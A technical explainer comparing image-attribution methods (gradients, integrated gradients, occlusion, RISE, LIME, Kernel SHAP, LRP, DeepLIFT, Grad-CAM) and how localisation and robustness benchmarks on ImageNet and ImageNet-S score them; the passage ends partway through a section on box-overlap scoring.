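# Comparing attribution methods on ImageNet: what localisation and robustness benchmarks can and cannot show

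## What is being compared when attribution methods are benchmarked on ImageNet?

Attribution methods are used to explain the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns photographs to classes such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". An attribution method gives every pixel in a photograph a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score for a chosen class. The numbers are drawn over the photograph as a heatmap and are meant to show where the evidence for the class lies. The many existing methods often produce quite different heatmaps for the same classifier and photograph. To choose between them, researchers score them on a shared collection of images, which for photographs of everyday things is usually ImageNet.

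### The classifier and the map

A classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. Out come as many numbers as there are classes, 1,000 for a standard ImageNet classifier. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

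p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both logits changes neither probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So the probability of "snowmobile" can rise because the logit for "ski" fell, even if the snowmobile logit didn't change. A heatmap for the logit can therefore differ from a heatmap for the probability.

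Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, treat the logit as the output to explain. They define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an image and a class and returns an attribution map. The map has one score per input value, and they average these over the three colour channels to get one score per pixel. A map for "goldfish" on one photograph does not show how the classifier handles goldfish in other photographs, and a map for "tench" on the same photograph may look different. The goldfish map also does not measure which pixels would be useful for recognising goldfish in general, because a classifier can ignore useful pixels or, if it has overfitted its training data, depend on useless ones.

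The methods compute their maps in different ways. Gradient-based methods take derivatives of the class score, perturbation-based methods alter the image and record the model's response, propagation-based methods pass the score backwards through the layers, and activation-based methods weight the feature maps of a late layer.

### ImageNet, its boxes and its masks

ImageNet is a database of some 14 million photographs organised by noun. Attribution benchmarks use a smaller part, now known as ImageNet-1K, which was used in an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was built. It has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. The photographs came from Flickr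 and other search engines, and paid online workers checked whether each one contained its intended class. Each image has only one label, even if it shows other objects. Comparisons of attribution methods mostly use the validation images, since their labels are public and the classifiers did not train on them.

Workers also drew a tight rectangle, or bounding box, round every instance of the labelled class, but not round other objects. All the validation images and about 40% of the training images have these boxes. In the average class, the object takes up 35.8% of the image area. A control map that spreads attribution evenly over the whole image, and so does not depend on the classifier, would therefore put about a third of its attribution inside the box.

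A bounding box around an object also includes background, such as the road around a bicycle. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, which outlines the objects themselves. Gao and colleagues built it to test programs that divide images into regions without human labels, and attribution researchers later adopted it. ImageNet-S has 12,419 validation images and 27,423 test images, all from the original ImageNet validation set. Annotators traced the objects in each image with polygons of some 400 to 500 points, producing masks that record which pixels belong to the object. The masks cover 919 of the 1,000 classes, because Gao and colleagues dropped classes such as bookshop, valley and library as impossible to segment. A benchmark that scores attribution maps against these masks therefore leaves out the scene-like classes, for which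 "the object" is hardly a sensible target.

ImageNet's labels are less reliable than their long use suggests. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the whole validation set with trained annotators and help from AI models, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Part of the gap probably comes from stricter class definitions, which Volkov and colleagues revised during the work. They also found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class and that 3.8% show none. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a window shade.

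This matters for attribution because someone has to choose which class the map explains. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) always explains the class that the classifier predicts. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) explains the official label if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.05, and the top prediction otherwise. On the photograph of the mouse, the first rule could produce a map for the keyboard and the second a map for the mouse. The set of images can also depend on the model. The same work scored maps against masks on 879 images for one classifier and 914 for another, because the second classifier was more accurate.

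### Localisation, robustness and faithfulness

Localisation is how far a map's high scores fall inside a region that the experimenter has chosen as the target, commonly the object's box or mask. One simple measure adds up the positive attribution inside the region T and divides by the positive attribution in the whole image:

localisation = (sum of A⁺ over pixels in T) / (sum of A⁺ over all pixels)

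Here A⁺ is a pixel's attribution if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A map scores 1 if all its positive attribution is on the object.

Robustness is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. To test it, the experimenter alters the image slightly, computes a new map for the same class and measures its distance from the original map. The property is called stability when the alteration is an ordinary one, such as noise, a small rotation or compression, and worst-case robustness when the experimenter searches for the small change that alters the map most. Both tests make most sense when the classifier's output barely changes, because a map should change when the decision does.

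Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the model computes. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ask, "Is the explanation following the model behavior?" A typical test blanks out the pixels with the highest attribution and records how fast the class score falls, and a steep fall is treated as evidence that the map is faithful.

Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the map, and it differs from all of these. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in language systems, and the distinction applies equally to images. Its example is a program that learns from human-written explanations to produce a textual reason for a model's decision. The reasons may persuade readers, but nothing guarantees that they match how the model reached its answer. The paper calls a plausible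 but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because people will act on it.

An attribution method can easily be robust and localise well without being faithful to the classifier. A method that returned the same blob in the middle of the frame for every image would be perfectly robust, and it would localise objects fairly well because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. But it would not be faithful, because its output wouldn't depend on the classifier. An edge detector's output can look like a careful drawing of the object and be equally uninformative about the model. Conversely, a faithful map of a classifier that depends on fine texture may look like static, and if the classifier's internal computation changes sharply when the image changes slightly, a faithful map must change sharply too.

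Localisation is closer to plausibility than the other two are. When the target region is a hand-drawn outline, the score measures agreement with a person's idea of where the evidence ought to be. This is more consistent than asking people whether they like the picture, but it still depends on human expectation.

### No true map to check against

When the labels are right, we can score a classifier by comparing its predicted classes with them and counting the errors. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that scoring an attribution map the same way would require a true map for each image, and such maps are generally not available for neural networks. They call the resulting problem the Challenge of Unverifiability. Without a true map, we can't check whether an attribution method's output is correct, so we can't check the score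 a metric gives it either.

The more obvious of two problems with benchmarking attribution methods on ImageNet is that nobody knows which parts of a natural photograph a given network depends on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes the true explanation for real-world datasets as "fundamentally ill-defined", because a model may have learned shortcuts that differ from human intuition.

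The other problem would remain even if we knew everything about the network. Hedström and colleagues write that true explanation labels require perfect knowledge of the model, but even perfect knowledge does not always settle how to divide credit among the inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a small example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, so when the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method they introduced, attributes the whole rise to the first input, because that input is the smaller one at every point on the straight line between start and finish. A rival method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results. Whichever input is switched on second gets all the credit, so each ends up with half. Sundararajan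 and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

Every benchmark score for a natural image is therefore a proxy. Localisation tests use a human outline as a substitute for the true attribution map, and pixel-blanking tests use the classifier's response to damaged images. Robustness tests use no substitute and measure only consistency. Hedström and colleagues argue that a metric's reliability can still be studied even where its validity cannot. One can change the image or the network trivially and check that the metric's scores stay stable, then scramble either one and check that the scores change. Failing either test counts against a metric, but a metric that passes both could still be consistently measuring the wrong thing.

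### Who is to blame for a bad score?

Written out in full, a score depends on a good deal more than the method under test:

score = metric(method, model, image, class)

The score can also change with the settings of the method and the metric, such as the layer the method reads from or the colour the metric uses to blank out pixels.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They ran 13 methods on eight classifiers with the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S. Their first metric checked whether the map's highest pixel lay inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM, the best-known activation-based method, scored 0.98 on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a newer network with a less compute-intensive form of attention. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so a pixel picked at random scored about 0.61. On a third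 network, Swin-B, Grad-CAM could accurately be described as localising perfectly or as putting about half its attribution off the object, depending on the metric. It scored 1.00 on the first metric but 0.51 on another, which measured the share of attribution inside the object's mask. A random map would score 0.18 on that second metric.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the attribution method failed. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "snowmobile" and the attribution map highlights the snow. The method may have produced a bad map of a classifier that recognised the vehicle. Or the classifier may have learned to associate snow with snowmobiles, in which case the map is good and the problem is in the classifier.

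| | Map highlights the vehicle | Map highlights the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the vehicle | Faithful map, high localisation score | Unfaithful map, low localisation score |
| Classifier relies on the snow | Unfaithful map, high localisation score | Faithful map, low localisation score |

The localisation score depends only on the column, so in the bottom row the wrong map gets a high score and the right one a low score. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) observes that scoring against object boxes assumes that the model uses only what is inside them. Real classifiers also use context. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that they use image backgrounds, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports a network that answered "puck" for every photograph in a test set, though none contained a puck.

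Sundararajan and colleagues had already met this problem in 2017. In their example, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, integrated gradients highlighted some of the leaf as well as the insect. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between a fault in the method, a fault in the model and a side effect of altering the image. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls the distinction impossible. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore abandoned scores and asked which mathematical rules, or axioms, a method should obey. However, Gevaert and colleagues note that methods which obey the axioms are not necessarily accurate, and that several methods can obey the same axioms and still give different maps for one prediction.

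It seems impossible to tell from a single score on a natural photograph whether the classifier or the attribution method is at fault, but further evidence can help. Sometimes experimenters know the classifier's fault because they planted it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. A map that highlights the snow is therefore correct for this classifier, even if it looks odd.

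Comparing several methods on one classifier also helps. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's highest pixel landed in the box 55% of the time. Integrated gradients scored 90%, and occlusion, which slides a blank patch across the image and records the drop in the class score, scored 88%. If the network were mainly using the background, two such different methods peaking on the object so often would be surprising. It is more likely that Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this kind of network. Nishankar and colleagues also favour this explanation, because they found that the network's last feature map, which Grad-CAM relies on, was much flatter across the image than Swin-B's. However, they measured this on only 20 images, and their eight networks differ in size as well as design, so the flat feature map is less certain as the cause than Grad-CAM's poor performance is as a result.

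The most direct check is to replace the snow in the photograph with grass. If the snowmobile logit falls sharply, the classifier was apparently using the snow. But a snowmobile on a lawn is outside the training distribution, and the logit may fall for that reason alone.

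## How do the families of methods compute a map?

Swapping the snow behind a snowmobile for grass and reading the logit again is already a small perturbation-based attribution, done by hand for one region. The established methods cover the whole image, and they differ in what they calculate for each pixel. A function with only two inputs is enough to show the differences:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

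ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Most convolutional networks use it in nearly every layer, and f is a tiny network with one hidden neuron. Suppose x1 and x2 stand for two patches of a photograph, each showing enough of a goldfish to identify it. The output is 1 when either or both patches are present, and 0 at the reference input (0, 0). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used such a function to illustrate saturation, where the output has stopped responding to further evidence. How much did each patch contribute to the output at (1, 1)?

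### Gradient-based methods

The simplest map is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used to visualise image classifiers:

A_i = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

S(x) is the logit of the chosen class and x_i is one value in the image. A forward pass computes the logit, and one backward pass then computes its derivatives with respect to all 150,528 values. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit would change if that value changed slightly. At (1, 1) both derivatives of f are 0, because x1 + x2 is 2 and a tiny change cannot bring it below 1.

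Many implementations show the derivative's absolute value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the derivative's sign depends on the surroundings. In their example, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball".

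Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value, at no extra cost:

A_i = x_i × ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the number means. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments as 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra euro would add more to the second investment's contribution. But if someone puts 100,000 euros into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local attributions and the contributions global ones.

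Smilkov and colleagues point out that, for images, the product can never give any attribution to a pixel with the value 0. If 0 means black, a black ball stays dark in the map however much the classifier relies on it. After the usual ImageNet normalisation, 0 is the dataset's average colour, so the problem affects pixels of that colour instead. Sharp edges in the photograph also reappear in the product, even if the gradient had none. For f, the product is still 0 and 0.

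Integrated gradients gets round the flat spot by taking derivatives all along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the image x:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In practice, the program blends the image with the reference in m proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between image and reference. For f, the line runs through the points (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 from there on, so each averages 0.5 and each input gets 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the full difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They found that 20 to 300 blends, each with a forward and a backward pass, bring the sum within 5% of the full difference, and they advise users to check the sum and add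 blends if it is off. For images, they usually use a black reference.

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over n copies of the image with random noise added:

A_i = (1/n) × Σ_k ∂S(x + noise_k) / ∂x_i

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad after finding that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best for them, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye, and they concede that the speckle in a plain gradient map might accurately reflect how the network decides. SmoothGrad doesn't solve the saturation problem in f. With 20% noise, x1 + x2 falls below 1 in only about one sample in 5,000, so a run of 50 samples almost always returns 0 for both inputs.

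### Perturbation-based methods

Perturbation-based methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they work on any classifier, but they take many more passes. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced, is the most direct:

A(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch greyed out)

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version in which the patch is a grey square that moves in fixed steps. On a 224 by 224 image, a 16-pixel square moving 8 pixels at a time has 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and each needs a forward pass. Greying out one pixel at a time would take 50,176 forward passes.

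For f, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each input a score of 0. A square large enough to cover both patches would produce a drop of 1. The size of the square also matters on real photographs. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, at random. Their method, RISE, starts with a coarse grid, say 7 by 7 cells, and keeps each cell with probability p. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the image size and crops it at a random offset, which gives a mask M with soft edges. The classifier then scores the image multiplied by each of N masks, and the map is the average of the masks, weighted by those scores:

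A_i = (1 / (N × E(M_i))) × Σ_k S(x × M_k) × M_k,i

E(M_i) is the average mask value at pixel i. Petsiuk and colleagues use the class probability for S. Coarse masks avoid the erratic responses that networks can give to scattered missing pixels and leave far fewer combinations to sample. Users still typically draw several thousand masks, and each mask requires a forward pass.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the soft edges, this score is the classifier's average output when pixel i is visible. If each input to f is kept half the time, x1 and x2 both score 1, because either one alone is enough to make the output 1. A third input with no effect on f would score 0.75, since the output is 1 for three of the four combinations of x1 and x2. A high RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of the map.

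LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random sets of them. It then looks for the weights w that best predict the class score from the list z of which superpixels are visible (1) or hidden (0):

minimise Σ_z π(z) × (S(x_z) − w_0 − Σ_k w_k z_k)² + a penalty for complexity

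Here x_z is the image with the hidden superpixels greyed out, and π(z) gives more influence to versions close to the original. Every pixel in superpixel k receives the attribution w_k. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, the default settings in LIME's code. If all four combinations of inputs to f count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives each input a weight of 0.5, with w_0 = 0.25. The fitted model predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1. As π concentrates on versions close to the original, both input weights shrink towards 0.

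Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's choice of π with one derived from Shapley values, the order-averaging method from economics described earlier. With M regions, and v(T) as the score when only the regions in T are visible, the Shapley value of region i is:

φ_i = Σ_T (|T|! × (M − |T| − 1)! / M!) × (v(T with i) − v(T))

The sum runs over all sets T that leave out region i. For f, whichever input appears first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Computing this exactly for 50 superpixels would take 2^50 passes, about a quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression, without the penalty, recovers Shapley values if a version with s visible regions has this weight:

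π = (M − 1) / ((M choose s) × s × (M − s))

With four regions, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to versions of the image showing one or three regions and 0.125 to versions showing two. The fully hidden and fully visible images get infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to match both exactly. LIME's default weights do not guarantee this. Kernel SHAP still has to sample. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods on ImageNet-S and proposes new ones, used 80 superpixels and 2,208 samples. This took 6.71 seconds per image on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, compared with 0.02 seconds for the plain gradient.

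### Propagation-based methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it back one layer at a time. Let a_i be the output of neuron i, w_ij its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and z_j the sum of everything that flows into j, including j's bias b_j, a constant fixed in training. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each neuron a share in proportion to what it put in:

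R_i = Σ_j (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j

If z_j is close to zero, the shares become enormous, so other rules change the fraction. Take a neuron with relevance 2 and no bias that received contributions of 3 and −1 from two positive inputs:

| Rule | Change to the fraction | Relevance passed back |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | None | 3 and −1 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 2 | Adds ε to the size of the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 |
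| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | Multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ | 2.4 and −0.4 |
| z-plus | Counts positive contributions only | 2 and 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Divides positive and negative contributions by separate totals, then scales them by α and −β | 4 and −2 |

LRP-epsilon loses some relevance (half of it here, because this ε is far larger than usual), while the other rules pass on the full 2. Raising γ brings LRP-gamma closer to z-plus. Each rule needs one forward and one backward pass. The choice of rule affects benchmark scores, and users often apply different rules to different layers.

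On f, LRP-0 assigns 0 to both inputs. The last step of the network computes 1 minus the hidden neuron's output, and that output is 0 at (1, 1). The constant 1 is a bias, so it receives all the relevance and none reaches the inputs. The other rules in the table give the same result because they all assign no relevance to a neuron whose output is 0.

Excitation backpropagation describes one of these rules as a random walk. The walk starts at the class neuron and steps back through the layers, moving to each next neuron with probability proportional to its positive contribution. The map shows how likely the walk is to reach each place. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that this is the z-plus rule.

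DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a reference input. It runs the network on the image and on the reference, and records how far each neuron's value moved between the two. For a ReLU with input z and output y, its Rescale rule uses the multiplier

m = (y − y′) / (z − z′)

where the dashes mark the values for the reference. At layers that only add up weighted inputs, the multipliers are the weights themselves. The program multiplies them backwards through the layers, as backpropagation does with derivatives, and finally multiplies by the change in each input. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

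In f, the hidden neuron's input goes from 1 at the reference to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights before and after the neuron are both −1 and their product is 1, so each input gets 0.5.

DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that are equal for every input:

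- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same criticism of LRP, but their example doesn't support it for LRP-0, which gives 3 and −1 for both networks if the biases receive their share of the relevance. LRP-gamma does fail the test, because with γ = 1 it gives the first input 1.5 in one network and 1.6 in the other.

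Guided backpropagation computes the plain gradient with one extra rule at each ReLU. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals. It takes one forward and one backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, although it often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. For f, it gives 0 and 0.

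The extra rule can also hide evidence against a class. In the first of the two networks above, raising x2 lowers the output whenever the outer ReLU is active, but guided backpropagation always gives x2 an attribution of 0.

### Activation-based methods

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid showing how strongly the network detected one pattern at each place. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, describe its steps, which come to:

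α_k = average over all cells of ∂S / ∂F_k

A = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × F_k)

F_k is the k-th feature map, and its weight α_k measures how much the class score would rise if the pattern became slightly stronger everywhere. If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and a cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6. The final ReLU sets negative results to 0, so Grad-CAM never shows evidence against the class. In ResNet-50 the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, and Grad-CAM enlarges the result to cover the photograph. It needs one forward pass and a backward pass only as far as the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. It cannot be applied to f, which has no feature maps.

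### Several correct answers

| Method | Attribution to x1 and x2 | What the number is | Typical passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0 | Rate of change at the image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Input times gradient | 0, 0 | The same rate, multiplied by the input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | 0, 0 (almost always) | Average rate of change near the image | 50 forward, 50 backward |
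| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | Share of the rise along a straight line from the reference | 20–300 of each |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | Drop after removing this input alone | 730 forward |
| RISE | 1, 1 | Average output when this input is visible | Several thousand forward |
| LIME | 0 to 0.5 each | Slope of a linear model fitted near the image | 1,000 forward |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | Average effect of adding this input, over all orders | About 2,200 forward |
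| LRP-0 | 0, 0 | Share of the output after the biases take theirs | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5, 0.5 | Share of the difference from the reference, layer by layer | 2 forward, 1 backward |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The scores of 0 and 0 show that the classifier would still recognise a goldfish after losing one patch. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 divide the credit for the output fairly between the patches. It would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the patches are irrelevant, since removing both takes the output from 1 to 0, or from the 0.5s that removing one patch would halve the output.

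The three methods that give 0.5 and 0.5 don't always agree either. For the function discussed earlier, which returns the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give all the credit to one input, while Shapley values split it equally. Shrikumar and colleagues wanted both inputs to receive credit, so they added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and approximates Shapley values more closely.

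### Where the families overlap

The results for f do not split by family. Integrated gradients differs from the plain gradient and matches DeepLIFT, while LRP-0 matches the plain gradient. Other papers also group the methods differently. Ancona and colleagues put input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT into one "backpropagation-based" group, because the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of pixels. Abhishek and Kamath class DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM as gradient-based methods. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) treats DeepLIFT as closely related to LRP.

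Some of the overlaps are exact. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-epsilon equals input times gradient in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, leaving aside the small ε. The proof is short for LRP-0. Write the relevance of each neuron as its output times some factor, R_j = a_j × c_j. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so a_j = z_j, and the LRP-0 rule becomes

R_i = Σ_j (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × z_j × c_j = a_i × Σ_j w_ij × c_j

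The sum runs over the active neurons, since inactive ones have no relevance. The factor c_i is therefore the weighted sum of the factors in the next layer. Backpropagation computes a gradient the same way, so at the input layer c_i is the gradient and R_i is input times gradient. LRP-0 and input times gradient are thus the same method on a ReLU network, even if a benchmark lists them separately. The z-plus and gamma rules are not equivalent to input times gradient, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret an "LRP" result in a table.

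Occlusion is similarly linked to gradients. Ancona and colleagues show that the drop in output from setting one input to zero equals that input times its average gradient between zero and its actual value. Integrated gradients also averages gradients, but it moves all the inputs together and so passes through the region where f is still rising. Occlusion moves only one input of f while the other stays at 1, where f is flat. DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients by replacing the gradient at each ReLU with its average between the reference and the image.

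LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in their weights and LIME's penalty. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes Kernel SHAP as one case of a general method in which one chooses a type of simple model, a way to vary the input and a measure of error, then fits the model. Lundberg and Lee place LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and Shapley values in one class, because each approximates the output as a sum of contributions from inputs that are either present or absent.

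*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts methods by the assumptions each one makes: what it means for an input to be absent, what the image is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which altered images count as nearby, and what quantity the layers pass back. This is more informative than a family name because it highlights the reference and path for integrated gradients and the altered images for LIME. The four families still help show what access a method needs and roughly how much computation it requires.

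### Vision transformers and newer variants

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and describes each with a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches, which makes 196 of them for a 224 by 224 image. In an attention layer, every token becomes a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

output_t = Σ_k A_tk × V_k

V_k is the content available from token k, and the attention weight A_tk determines how much of it goes into token t. The network computes the attention weights separately for each image by comparing tokens and applying softmax.

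Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods run on a vision transformer without changes, although for Grad-CAM users rearrange the tokens of a late layer into a 14 by 14 grid. LRP needs new rules because its original ones assume fixed weights, while attention weights depend on the input. A patch can therefore affect the output through its content or by changing how much attention other patches get. Layer normalisation adds another dependence on the input because it rescales each token by its own mean and spread. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that attention and layer normalisation together break the principle that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer.

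One remedy is to treat the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and pass relevance back through the tokens' content alone. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, also passes relevance through the softmax and the comparison between tokens, so a patch can get credit for directing attention. AttnLRP therefore explains part of how the attention pattern arose, which the first method treats as fixed.

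The equality between LRP-0 and input times gradient also fails in transformers, which mostly use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. LRP-0 in effect multiplies by the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, while the gradient multiplies by the slope. Both are 1 for an active ReLU, but for a GELU with an input of 1, the ratio is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08.

Comparisons from 2026 include several methods made for transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* tests Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization and Generic Attention Explainability, which both combine attention maps with gradients. It also tests DAVE, which averages over transformed copies of the image to remove the grid pattern that the patches leave in the map. The paper's own method, the Routing Game, adds a temperature to the alpha-beta rule. At temperature 1 it is the ordinary rule, and lower temperatures send more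 of the relevance to the strongest contributors. The Routing Game takes 0.17 seconds per image on ViT-B/16, or 8.66 seconds when it averages over 50 transformed copies.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* concentrates on successors to integrated gradients:

| Variant | Difference from integrated gradients | Setting in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Adapts the path to avoid steep gradients | 200 steps |
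| Integrated Decision Gradients | Gives more weight to the stretch where the logit changes fastest | 50 steps |
| Blur-IG | Starts from a blurred image and sharpens it | 50 steps |
| Expected Gradients | Averages over many reference images | 50 samples from 100 training images |
| Reveal-IG | Averages the model's response over noisy images, with less noise at each step | 50 steps with 10 samples each |

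Reveal-IG is the new method in that comparison, and its extra samples raise the time per image on ResNet-50 to 1.1 seconds, from about 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients. The same work measured where along the path each method collects its attribution. Integrated gradients, Guided IG and Blur-IG collect most of it early, while the input is still far from the photograph. The same happens with the function f, where integrated gradients collects all the attribution in the first half of the path, before the output saturates. Reveal-IG collects most of its attribution late, when the noisy images already resemble the photograph.

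## How is localisation scored against object boxes and masks?

Most ImageNet comparisons of attribution maps check how well each map falls on the labelled object. Three measures are common, and a map can do well on the first and badly on the other two.

### Three scores for the same map

The pointing game uses only the highest-valued pixel in the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang et al., 2016) introduced it together with excitation backpropagation. If that pixel lies on an object of the chosen class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for a class is hits / (hits + misses), and the overall score is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues also counted pixels up to 15 pixels outside the object as hits, to avoid penalising methods with very coarse maps.

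Attribution share, which some papers call relevance mass accuracy, is the ratio introduced earlier of positive attribution inside the box or mask to all positive attribution. Weak positive attribution spread over the background lowers the score. But a map with negative attribution (evidence against the class) over most of the object can still score 1, as long as its few positive pixels are all on the object.

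Box overlap turns the map into a rectangle first. The program rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected region. It then compares this box with the annotator's:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's box is 0.5 or more. If both boxes are squares and the predicted one lies inside the object's box, its sides must be at least 71% as long to pass. Box overlap therefore rewards maps that cover the whole object, while a map can pass the pointing game with a single pixel on part of the object, such as a dog's nose.

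Suppose the object is a rectangle filling 20% of the image:

| Map | Pointing game | Attribution share | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a patch of the object covering 5% of the image, 0.1 everywhere else | Hit | 0.45 | Miss (IoU at most 0.25) |
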